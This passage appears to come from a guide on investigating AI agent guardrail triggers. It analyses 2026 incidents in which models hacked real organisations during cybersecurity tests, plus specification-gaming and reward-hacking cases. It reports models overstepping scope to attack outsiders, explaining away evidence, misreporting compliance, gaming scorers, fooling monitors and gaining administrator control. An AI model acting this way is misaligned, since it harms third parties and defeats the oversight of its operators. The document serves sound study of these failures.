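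Replays built from real work seem harder to recognise as tests. Outside judges had much more trouble recognising Biyani and colleagues' tests when they came from real developers' sessions than from benchmarks. OpenAI's post on *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports a similar advantage for real conversations. For behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less frequent once GPT-5.4 was in use, its replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts.

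Starting from a real trace helps an investigation of a guardrail trigger, but the edits can undo that advantage. A sentence in capital letters about supervisor approval, inserted just before a suspicious refund, may look to the agent like a hint about what the test is for. The investigator can instead put the clarification in the standing instructions, where the shop would normally put it, and match their style. The investigator can also run a control edit of similar length and tone about something irrelevant, such as how to format order numbers. If the control reduces violations as much as the clarification does, the wording of the approval rule was probably not the cause. Anthropic has also used replays to investigate its own 2026 incidents, in which the agents' beliefs about whether they were in a test were part of what needed explaining.

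## A diagnosis that was reversed: Anthropic's cyber incidents of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. No guardrail had fired. Anthropic found the incidents by searching the records of 141,006 test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet, which it did because OpenAI had just disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. The investigators then had to decide, as they would after a guardrail trigger, whether the specification was faulty or the agents had misbehaved. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mostly blamed the set-up. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) put much more of the blame on the models.

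In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in records that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

### Faults in the exercises

All four incidents happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of data. An outside company built the exercises. The models ran without the filters that stop Anthropic's released models from hacking, which is normal for such tests.

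| Model | Runs | Fault or trap in the exercise | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | Copied and altered the company's user data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | The fictional company's documents referred to a real public registry of software | Published a harmful package that 15 systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
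| Internal research model | 1 | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into one outside system |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | The command to abandon the task did not work | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's details |

The exercises also shared two faults. Every prompt said that the model had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and none named the systems in scope or limited where the model could look for the hidden data.

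A model that is wrongly told it has no internet access has a reason to treat every real website as an imitation. An instruction not to use the internet would have applied whether or not there was a connection. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". It also asks them to list the targets and permitted actions, and to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline.

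### The July verdict and the September revision

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software and set-up around a model. It argued that the models had been asked to carry out an attack, had been told that they could not reach any real systems, and had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for part of the exercise. Such exercises often contain realistic details, so a target that looks real is not clear evidence that it is real. Anthropic saw no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and the newest of the three models had stopped when it recognised a real company.

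The same report contained evidence against this verdict. Opus 4.7 had recognised in all four runs that its target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 had written that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then talked itself out of believing that the internet was real. Anthropic also conceded that a human participant would probably have realised, from the lengths Mythos 5 had to go to, that this was no longer an exercise, which means the model failed an informal substitution test.

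By the end of August, Anthropic described the incidents as both a failure of operational security and a failure of the models. The September assessment named two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims in July about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The models made an honest mistake only if they held a false belief, and the main evidence for that belief had been their own written reasoning. AISI had been more careful on 4 August, when it reported a separate incident involving Mythos 5. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, it said it was uncertain how far the model recognised that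 it was acting against real people.

For the September assessment, Anthropic compared evidence from reading the models' reasoning and actions, interrupting the recorded runs to ask questions, replaying them with edits, and examining the models' internal activity. It did this in depth only for the first three incidents.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After failing for most of the session, it found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that instead.

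When Anthropic interrupted the run at various points and asked whether the company was real, the model answered yes 89% of the time. But it also answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised to access the system. Its most common explanation was that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers.

Anthropic tested both beliefs by editing the record and letting the model continue:

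| Addition to the record | Only read from the real system | Tried to change data, get past a login or scan the system | Total acting on the real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Registration record of a business several years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Notice on the system that access is not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Operator's note forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The registration record made no difference, which is unsurprising because the model already accepted that the company was real. Both statements about permission made a large difference. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays per condition. If that is the number, the true rate behind the 0% could still be as high as 6%.

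These results suggest that the missing scope contributed a lot to the incident. If the prompt had listed the permitted systems, Opus 4.7 might well have left the company alone. But the missing scope does not fully excuse the model. It had no evidence of an arrangement, and it considered ownership or authorisation in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic later asked who had granted permission and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. By then it had deleted a user's account, whereas a careful contractor who found a real company's customer records would have asked before deleting anything.

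The diagnosis for Opus 4.7 is therefore both a gap in the specification and unwanted behaviour, mainly a failure to check an assumption. The evidence for deliberate disregard is weak, because the model stopped when it learned that it had no permission.

### Mythos 5 and the evidence it explained away

Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to publish the harmful package. It kept describing the internet as a simulation, and when security companies' scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

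Anthropic tested whether the model could recognise real systems by showing each tool output from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly done so for only about 1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

The comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model could ignore it. The copies also had not seen the prompt that denied any internet access, and a reasonable reader of that prompt would need more evidence to believe it had access. Even so, the original model kept receiving signs that the prompt was wrong, and it never tested this systematically.

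The model's answers to questions also changed in a suspicious way. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That fell to about 15% by action 250 of nearly 1,900, and to close to zero when the package went online, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown over the same period.

The replays are a more direct test of the July verdict. If Mythos 5 acted because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it act less often. Anthropic added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate information, just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of them, the same as before. In one replay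 it wrote that it was looking at the real registry or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

Only unambiguous evidence stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never used that route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish the package. A false belief about whether the target was real cannot be the whole explanation, even if Mythos 5 does avoid targets it knows to be real, because an agent that accepts a serious chance of harming strangers ought to stop and find out.

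### Reminders that wore off

Anthropic also inserted a reminder telling Mythos 5 to interact only with the systems explicitly named in its task. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing it had read, it stopped in 90% of replays. The rate fell to 55% after one further turn of the model's own activity, 45% after two and 40% after three. The other two models Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern.

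This complicates the clarification test. An instruction may stop a suspicious action if it comes immediately before it, but may not if it comes at the start of a run that lasts for hours. An investigator testing a better prompt should therefore let the agent work for a while between the new wording and the point where it could take the suspicious action.

AISI investigated an incident in its own testing. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and Mythos 5 still took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. This behaviour can therefore occur without a mistakenly open connection. In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a volunteer who had nothing to do with the test.

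*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated replays of that run. During long tasks, a model's earlier record becomes too long to keep, so a summary replaces it. The researchers added lines to this summary that suggested or said that the volunteer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every replay, even with 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

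With so few replays, the true rate under that last condition could be from about 3% to 31%. The summary also contained older notes that supported the attack, and an operator would normally put such an order in the prompt. But the statements of fact were plain and the prohibition was explicit, so it is hard to blame the remaining attacks on unclear wording.

For Mythos 5, the specification was faulty and the model also misbehaved, and correcting the specification alone would probably not have been enough. Anthropic suspects that a training decision contributed to the misbehavior. It had trained one version with exercises that rewarded accepting failure when a task was legitimately blocked, and another without them. It released the second, partly because employees found it more usable. Later, it trained an intermediate version further on a broader set of these exercises. The resulting model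 averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake, but it has not found a single root cause.

### The model that stopped

In July, the internal research model had looked like the best behaved of the three models. After its target shut down, it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, decided it was a replica, and attacked a neighbouring system. When it recognised the name of a real company, it declared that company out of scope and stopped.

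Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, for up to ten actions each time, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If every further ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, its chance of having stopped would reach 50% after about 120 actions. But the decisions may not be independent, and Anthropic thinks the model could plausibly have continued indefinitely. The good outcome that supported the July verdict may have been luck.

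The model's belief affected its behavior. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and it always stopped when Anthropic started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. This is its biggest difference from Mythos 5, which kept going while conceding that its target might be real.

The model's belief that it was in a simulation was still poorly founded. In its original reasoning, it classed 31% of the evidence from its tests as pointing to a real system, while a separate copy that saw the pieces one at a time classed 66% that way. Some evidence did suggest a simulation, including replies that arrived implausibly fast. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model decided in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation.

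In another replay, Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up within four turns in every replay that started when the target disappeared, and within ten turns in 40% of those that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real. The original exercise contributed to the incident by setting an impossible task with no approved way to stop. The model's biased reasoning became dangerous once it had to find a target somewhere, and a way out would probably have prevented this incident.

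The case for excusing the early version of Opus 4.6 is even stronger. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised this, and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. It tried seven more times during the run. It then went looking for the target and broke into somebody else's machine.

The model never claimed to be in a simulation. It treated the outside machine as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages and considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated party in 1%. It never questioned whether it had permission. Anthropic is least concerned about this incident, largely because of the model's attempts to stop, but has examined it only briefly. The broken command explains why the model was still working, and the missing scope partly explains why it looked elsewhere, but neither justified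 reading a stranger's personal information.

### Nine models in the same three places

Anthropic then ran a substitution test, putting nine of its models at the critical moment of each of the first three incidents and letting them take one turn. The table shows how often a model did not go ahead. Most values are approximate because they were read from a chart.

| Model making the decision | In Mythos 5's run | In the research model's run | In Opus 4.7's run |
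|---|---|---|---|
| The model from the original run | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 4.8 | 80% | 22–27% | 47–49% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | 47–49% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

In Mythos 5's run, every other model held back more often than Mythos 5 did, and most held back more than half the time. This suggests that the cause was something about Mythos 5. In Opus 4.7's run, only Mythos 5.1 held back more than half the time, so the situation seems to have misled most of the models.

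In the research model's run, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 almost always went ahead, as the research model did, while the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. Here too, the choice of replacement model could have decided the verdict. Opus 5 never went ahead in Mythos 5's run, so a model's record in one situation is a poor guide to how it will act in another.

One company trained all nine models, so they may behave similarly. Each also started with the first model's reasoning and actions up to that point. Anthropic therefore built simulated exercises that models could work through from the beginning. In a misconfigured exercise that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

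Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated exercises that named a target in scope, and measured how often Anthropic's and OpenAI's models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or less, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. In these exercises, at least, naming the target did not stop Mythos 5 from going outside the scope.

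Models can have low attack rates for different reasons. When Opus 5 held back, its reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles and so might attack more often if the obstacles were smaller. The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct rather than better recognition of tests.

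A model that attacks what it says is a simulation may still cause harm in real work. In every severely harmful run of Anthropic's simulated exercise, the model correctly claimed that the environment or the people in it were fake. But Mythos 5 made the same claim on the real internet, where it was false. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful actions as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

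### What a model says about itself

Questioning an agent afterwards can suggest, in a way its actions do not, that it could recognise what its operator wanted. METR reported in 2025 that a model which had cheated on tasks admitted, when asked, that its hacks were unwanted. Such an admission does not show that the model was thinking about this when it acted, because the question may have prompted the judgement.

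The 2026 incidents contain many examples of this gap. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed AISI's incident and found that six of seven models often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said the attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since the gap was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the volunteer was real.

Anthropic found that "What's going on?" often produced a different answer from "Are you connected to the real internet?" It also found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its ordinary answers, but in 27% when the prompt said the answer was a private note that the operators would not read. This suggests that the model's account changes with its audience, although Anthropic describes the effect as modest.

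When Mythos 5 admitted a small chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and claimed to be certain that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. The admission and the claim of certainty cannot both be honest reports of the same belief, but the exchange doesn't show which was false.

Investigators should treat a model's confession as cautiously as its denial. The research model at least partly admitted bias every time Anthropic asked about it, and fully admitted it in 60% of answers. But Anthropic accused the model, in the question itself, of explaining away the evidence that the internet was real, and a model may agree with a critical questioner just to please them. A better reason to believe the admission is that the separate copy interpreted the same evidence differently.

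An investigator can check a model's answers by looking at the direction of its errors. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the volunteer was real. One was that the volunteer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the volunteer was simulated, and Mythos 5 produced the most. Honest errors would probably have supported both conclusions. However, the researchers knew the volunteer was real when they made the list, which may have made bad arguments for that answer harder to notice.

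### Written reasoning and internal activity

An agent writes its reasoning before it acts, so a later question cannot have shaped that reasoning, but it can still be incomplete. Anthropic cites its own tests and a 2026 study by Betley and colleagues as evidence that models do not always write down everything they are thinking. In the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, models mentioned real-world harm at any point in 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model. A model that did not mention harm may never have considered it, or may have considered it without writing it down.

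An agent's written reasoning is more useful as evidence when it counts against the agent. Opus 4.7 wrote that it was handling real users' data, and it had no apparent reason to invent that. Mythos 5's claims about a simulation excused what it was about to do, so they needed support from other evidence.

Such claims can also mislead an automatic monitor. Anthropic ran one of its internal monitors over the recorded runs, and the monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. With the research model, the monitor flagged the incident only when it could read the reasoning, because the model had written there about the harm it was causing. A reviewer can avoid both errors by judging the actions alone first and then reading the reasoning.

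Anthropic also tested the judge that guards Claude Code. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the research model's. The research model's figure may be low because the judge is instructed to allow the intended activities of such exercises, and the research model's run looked unusually similar to an ordinary exercise. An operator who compared the three models by how often they triggered the judge would have concluded that the research model was by far the safest.

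Anthropic looked for beliefs that the models had not written down, using two tools that analyze internal activity. One, a natural language autoencoder, turns a model's activity at a given point into a paragraph describing it. The other, the template lens, measures how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word.

In 234 of its actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the first tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. The second tool found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences. The model may therefore have had doubts that it did not express.

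This evidence is weak. The first tool's output can include false details, and the second gives only a score for a single word. For 4% of Mythos 5's answers that its actions were harmless, the first tool described the model as rationalising, for example as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the description may only restate the text. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own.

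### How firm the September verdict is

Anthropic says its edits and simulated tool outputs could not perfectly reproduce the original conditions. It also notes that the replays resumed each run partway through, so some of the misbehaviour may have been a continuation of harmful behaviour already in the record. Language models classified most of the results, and people could check only some of them. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in differences between conditions, such as the fall from 69% to 23% for Opus 4.7, than in any single rate.

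Anthropic also writes that it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than replays or internal activity, because researchers have more experience interpreting the first two. This is surprising, because the models' own statements had misled it in July. The replays changed the diagnosis by showing which of the stated beliefs affected the models' actions. Replays have their own weaknesses, but these do not depend on a model's honesty about itself.

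Anthropic was investigating its own models, and both verdicts affected its reputation. The second verdict was less favorable to the models than the first, and more favorable to the people who had set up the exercises. AISI's researchers reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5 from a different incident, which makes the second verdict more credible. But their work was not fully independent, because the two teams shared transcripts and discussed their findings, and AISI had run the exercise in which its incident occurred.

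Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an outside investigation of all four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR's investigators. AISI is giving METR the transcripts of its own incident.

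## Looking for unwanted behaviour that triggered nothing

No guardrail fired during Anthropic's four hacking incidents, which the company found only by searching its records. A trigger log would not have helped, because it contains only actions that somebody foresaw and wrote a check for.

The log is therefore a biased sample of what an agent does. Suppose the refund shop reviews a month's 40 triggers of its approval rule and finds that 25 delayed refunds that should have been immediate. In the same month, the agent split 30 large refunds into parts of less than 200 dollars, none of which triggered the rule. A manager who reads only the log will see 25 reasons to relax the rule but won't see the split refunds, which are a reason to add one. If the shop repeats this review every month, its rules will probably get looser however the agent behaves.

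Some of the unwanted behaviour missing from the logs breaks a written rule that no check enforces. The rest breaks no rule, and it is harder to find because nobody knows what to search for. The best record of it comes from researchers who collect examples of specification gaming, such as the split refunds.

### Two collections of loopholes

In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, merged several existing lists of examples of specification gaming and invited people to submit more through an online form. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that announced the list, limits it to behaviour that is clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues counted about 60 examples in *Specification gaming* (2020), and there were more than 70 by the time of AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*.

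*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from a field in which a computer generates many candidate designs, scores them, and makes varied copies of the best. The editors of the collection advertised on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. The contributors are co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand. Some describe designs that were better than anyone expected, so not all 32 are examples of gaming the score.

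In one of the simplest cases on Krakovna's list, a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting and placing the block was difficult, so the arm flipped it upside down, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. A fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the red block to line up with the blue one.

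In a case from Lehman and colleagues, Petr Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some of the winners were tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. The new winners had a heavy head on top of a long pole. They fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which scored almost ten times as well as before without jumping. Krcah learned this only by watching them, because the scores looked like a success.

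Charles Ofria's experiment shows the risk of testing agents separately from their real work. He wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever one mutated, he measured its copying speed in an isolated test and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then rose again. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms that survived stopped copying when they received those inputs. Ofria randomised the inputs, but organisms that used their speed-up only half the time still had an even chance of passing. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed in the live population.

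Collections like these show what kinds of failure are possible. An operator can look for equivalents in their own system, such as a refund agent that is scored on how many complaints it closes and closes them without helping anyone. But the collections can't show how often gaming happens, because people picked the cases that interested them and didn't count the experiments that went as planned or the odd results that researchers fixed and forgot.

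The same limit applies to newer catalogues. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. The cases came from public reports, private reports by companies, and cheating in METR's own tests (METR, 2026). Deceptive incidents are more likely to be written up than dull ones, so these figures don't show that more than half of all agent misbehaviour is deceptive.

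### Cases from language-model agents

The language-model cases often involve tests of programming skill. In one from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the scoring software for the correct answer, which the scorer had already worked out, and returned that. It also disabled a step that the scorer needed to measure the running time. (Reward hacking is another name for specification gaming.)

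METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on another set, where the model could read the entire scoring function. On one task in that second set, o3 eventually did it in every run. The two sets also differed in difficulty and in the software around the model, so METR could not isolate the cause.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes later cases. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which web-research test it was taking and looked for the answer key. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. In June, Cursor had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, and judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from finding a known fix instead of working one out.

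For more than two months, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system during training, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the activity crashed the system in early July 2026. Gaming also occurs in ordinary work. Rogero cites a study by the research lab Transluce, which found that agents in real coding sessions lied about their success or weakened the monitoring of their work. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained severe cases.

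How people count such behaviour can change what they conclude about a model. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR was estimating how long a task the model could complete, measured by the time a person would need. The Decoder reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

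Controlled studies can measure rates because the researchers choose the tasks before seeing the results. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses eight settings, five of which involve no programming. In one, the model must summarise several articles, but one file is empty. The scoring program checks only that every answer exists and has the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program and made up a summary of the missing article. Every leading model tested gamed some runs in most settings, but these models were old when the study appeared.

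An operator can't assume that a rate from such a study applies to their own deployment. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted known loopholes in 21 text games and found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

### Whether the specification or the agent is at fault

The early literature mostly blamed the specification. Krakovna and colleagues attributed gaming to a badly specified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". (RL, or reinforcement learning, is training by trial and error on a score.) *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) made this almost true by definition. Each of its small test worlds has a score that the agent receives and a hidden score that reflects what the designer wants. If the two differ, the problem counts as a specification problem.

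This was reasonable for the agents of the time. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, designers gave an agent points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly without finishing the race. The agent had no concept of a race and no information about what people wanted except the score, so it could not do better when the score was wrong.

A language model has much more to go on. METR showed o3 its plan for the graphics-chip task and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its hacks were acceptable. METR's experiment with instructions is better evidence than these answers. On a different task, METR ran o3 20 times with each of these prompts:

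| Addition to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to game the task |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs each, chance could easily produce differences from the original prompt as large as any of these. It is hard to argue that o3 would have behaved if someone had told it what they wanted.

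More specific instructions work better. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the exploit that each setting offered. This cut gaming to nearly zero in a sales task but reduced it less in programming tasks. Telling models to skip any summary they could not write brought the rate of invented summaries below 3% for every model except Grok, at 7%. The original instructions had therefore contributed a good deal to the problem. But operators cannot forbid every exploit this way, because they cannot anticipate them all.

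Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, tested what agents do when they have read the relevant rule. They built 97 workplace scenarios in which an agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule, for instance by making a payment that still needed a second signature. Many of the tools had an emergency option that let the action through. They put the rule in an internal document and strongly instructed the agent to finish the job. Twelve open models broke the rule in 43.6% of these runs on average. In 98.3% of the violations, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 violations that a judging model examined, the agent had written the rule down before acting.

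The operator's instructions were partly responsible, because the set-up told agents not to leave the task unfinished and sent them back to work up to six times. Without that pressure, the average violation rate fell to 32.2%. When the pressure remained but the user stated the rule directly, the average was 8.5%. But with the pressure and the rule in a document, one model broke the rule in 1.0% of runs and another in 89.7%, so the specification doesn't fully explain the violations.

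The agent's misbehaviour may itself result from a faulty specification in its training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and the trained versions gamed their tests between 32% and 170% more often. If the developer's scoring rewarded shortcuts, that scoring was also a faulty specification. The operator can't repair it, so for the operator's purposes the fault lies in the agent.

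Some cases require judgement. Krakovna told AI Impacts that it can be hard to distinguish gaming from a lack of ability in language models. In one of METR's tasks, for example, agents often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as cheating but was unsure whether it really was. An agent may also lack the facts it needs to follow a rule, as the agents did in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*.

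### Rules that no tool enforced

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) uses the airline tasks in τ²-bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 had found a way around the ban on changing cheap bookings. The agent receives the airline's policy as a document, but the booking tools don't enforce it and carry out any properly formed request. If the agent cancels a ticket that the policy says it can't cancel, the cancellation goes through without an error, and the agent may report that all went well.

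GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap model, attempted each of the 50 tasks five times and succeeded in 29.6% of the runs. In 78% of the failures, the booking database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. The share of failures with a silent policy violation is probably lower, since the database would also be wrong if the agent left out a change that the policy allowed.

Reddy and colleagues then added four fixed checks. Each is a short piece of ordinary code that reads the database before a change goes through, compares the change with one rule, and allows it or rejects it with a reason. The success rate rose to 42.0%. In a repeat with 750 new runs per condition, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. With the stronger GPT-5.2, it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though this test was smaller and the true gain could be close to zero.

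The checks varied greatly in quality:

| Rule that the check enforced | Rejections | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Apply the baggage allowance correctly | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The baggage check needs repair, since it was wrong 40 times out of 42, and an investigator who read only these triggers might notice it most. But the cancellation check accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and before the researchers added it, the log contained no sign that the agent was cancelling tickets against the policy.

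Fixed checks work only for rules that code can check using the available records. They also help less where tools already enforce the rules. Extra checks brought no improvement on the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools block forbidden changes. The researchers wrote and tested the airline checks on the same 50 tasks, so the gain could be smaller on new ones. Some of the gain may also have come from the reasons given with each rejection, which the agent could use to correct its mistakes.

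An agent can get a perfect score on a task and still break a rule. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored perfectly on τ²-bench, and found that it broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them. Many of the violations were minor. In the full set of runs, the most common was sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same step. Operators should decide which violations matter before they start looking for ones that triggered nothing.

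### Reading a random sample of untriggered runs

The most direct way to estimate what the guardrails missed is to read some of the runs that triggered nothing. Suppose the shop's agent completes 100,000 runs in a month, and 1,000 of them contain a trigger. Reviewers read 3,000 of the other 99,000, chosen at random, and find unwanted behaviour in three. The estimate for all the untriggered runs is

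99,000 × 3 / 3,000 = 99

This estimate is rough because it rests on three cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 to 290. If the reviewers had found 30 cases in 30,000 runs, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to about 67 to 141. Finding no cases in 3,000 runs would still be consistent with as many as 99 cases overall.

The shop can now estimate what share of the runs with unwanted behaviour its guardrails catch. If 50 of the 1,000 triggered runs involved unwanted behaviour, the guardrails caught 50 of about 149 such runs, or about a third. Because of sampling uncertainty, the true share could be from about 15% to 71%.

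Reviewers' mistakes matter a lot when cases are this rare. If they wrongly flag one harmless run in 1,000, they will report about three cases in a sample of 3,000 even if the agent did nothing wrong, so a second person should confirm each one. Reviewers will also miss some violations, and the shop can measure how often by mixing in runs with known violations. If they catch 60% of those, the estimate rises from 99 to 165.

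Reviewers should read whole runs, because a refund split into several payments looks harmless when each payment is viewed alone. They should ask whether the shop would have wanted the result, as well as whether the agent broke a rule. They should also check the records instead of trusting the agent's final report. Lee and colleagues had a model classify 178 violations, and the agent's report falsely claimed compliance in 60 of them and admitted the violation in only 67.

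Reading random runs is slow, so an operator may prefer to read suspicious ones. METR did this by inspecting o3's unusually high scores. The shop might set aside the 9,000 untriggered runs in which a customer received several refunds and read 1,500 of them. If it finds 12 cases, that implies about 72 in the group. Targeted reading is a good way to find examples to learn from, but the shop still has to randomly sample the remaining 90,000 runs. If it reads 1,500 of those and finds nothing, there could still be up to 180 cases among them.

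### Comparing two checks

If an operator already has two ways of finding unwanted behaviour, the overlap between them gives another estimate of the total amount. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way. They catch, mark and release some animals, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one check compares the shop's payments with its delivery records and finds 40 cases that people then confirm. A language model that reads the conversations finds 30 confirmed cases, and 12 cases are on both lists. The language model therefore found 12 of the payment check's 40, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all cases, its own 30 finds imply a total of 100. In general,

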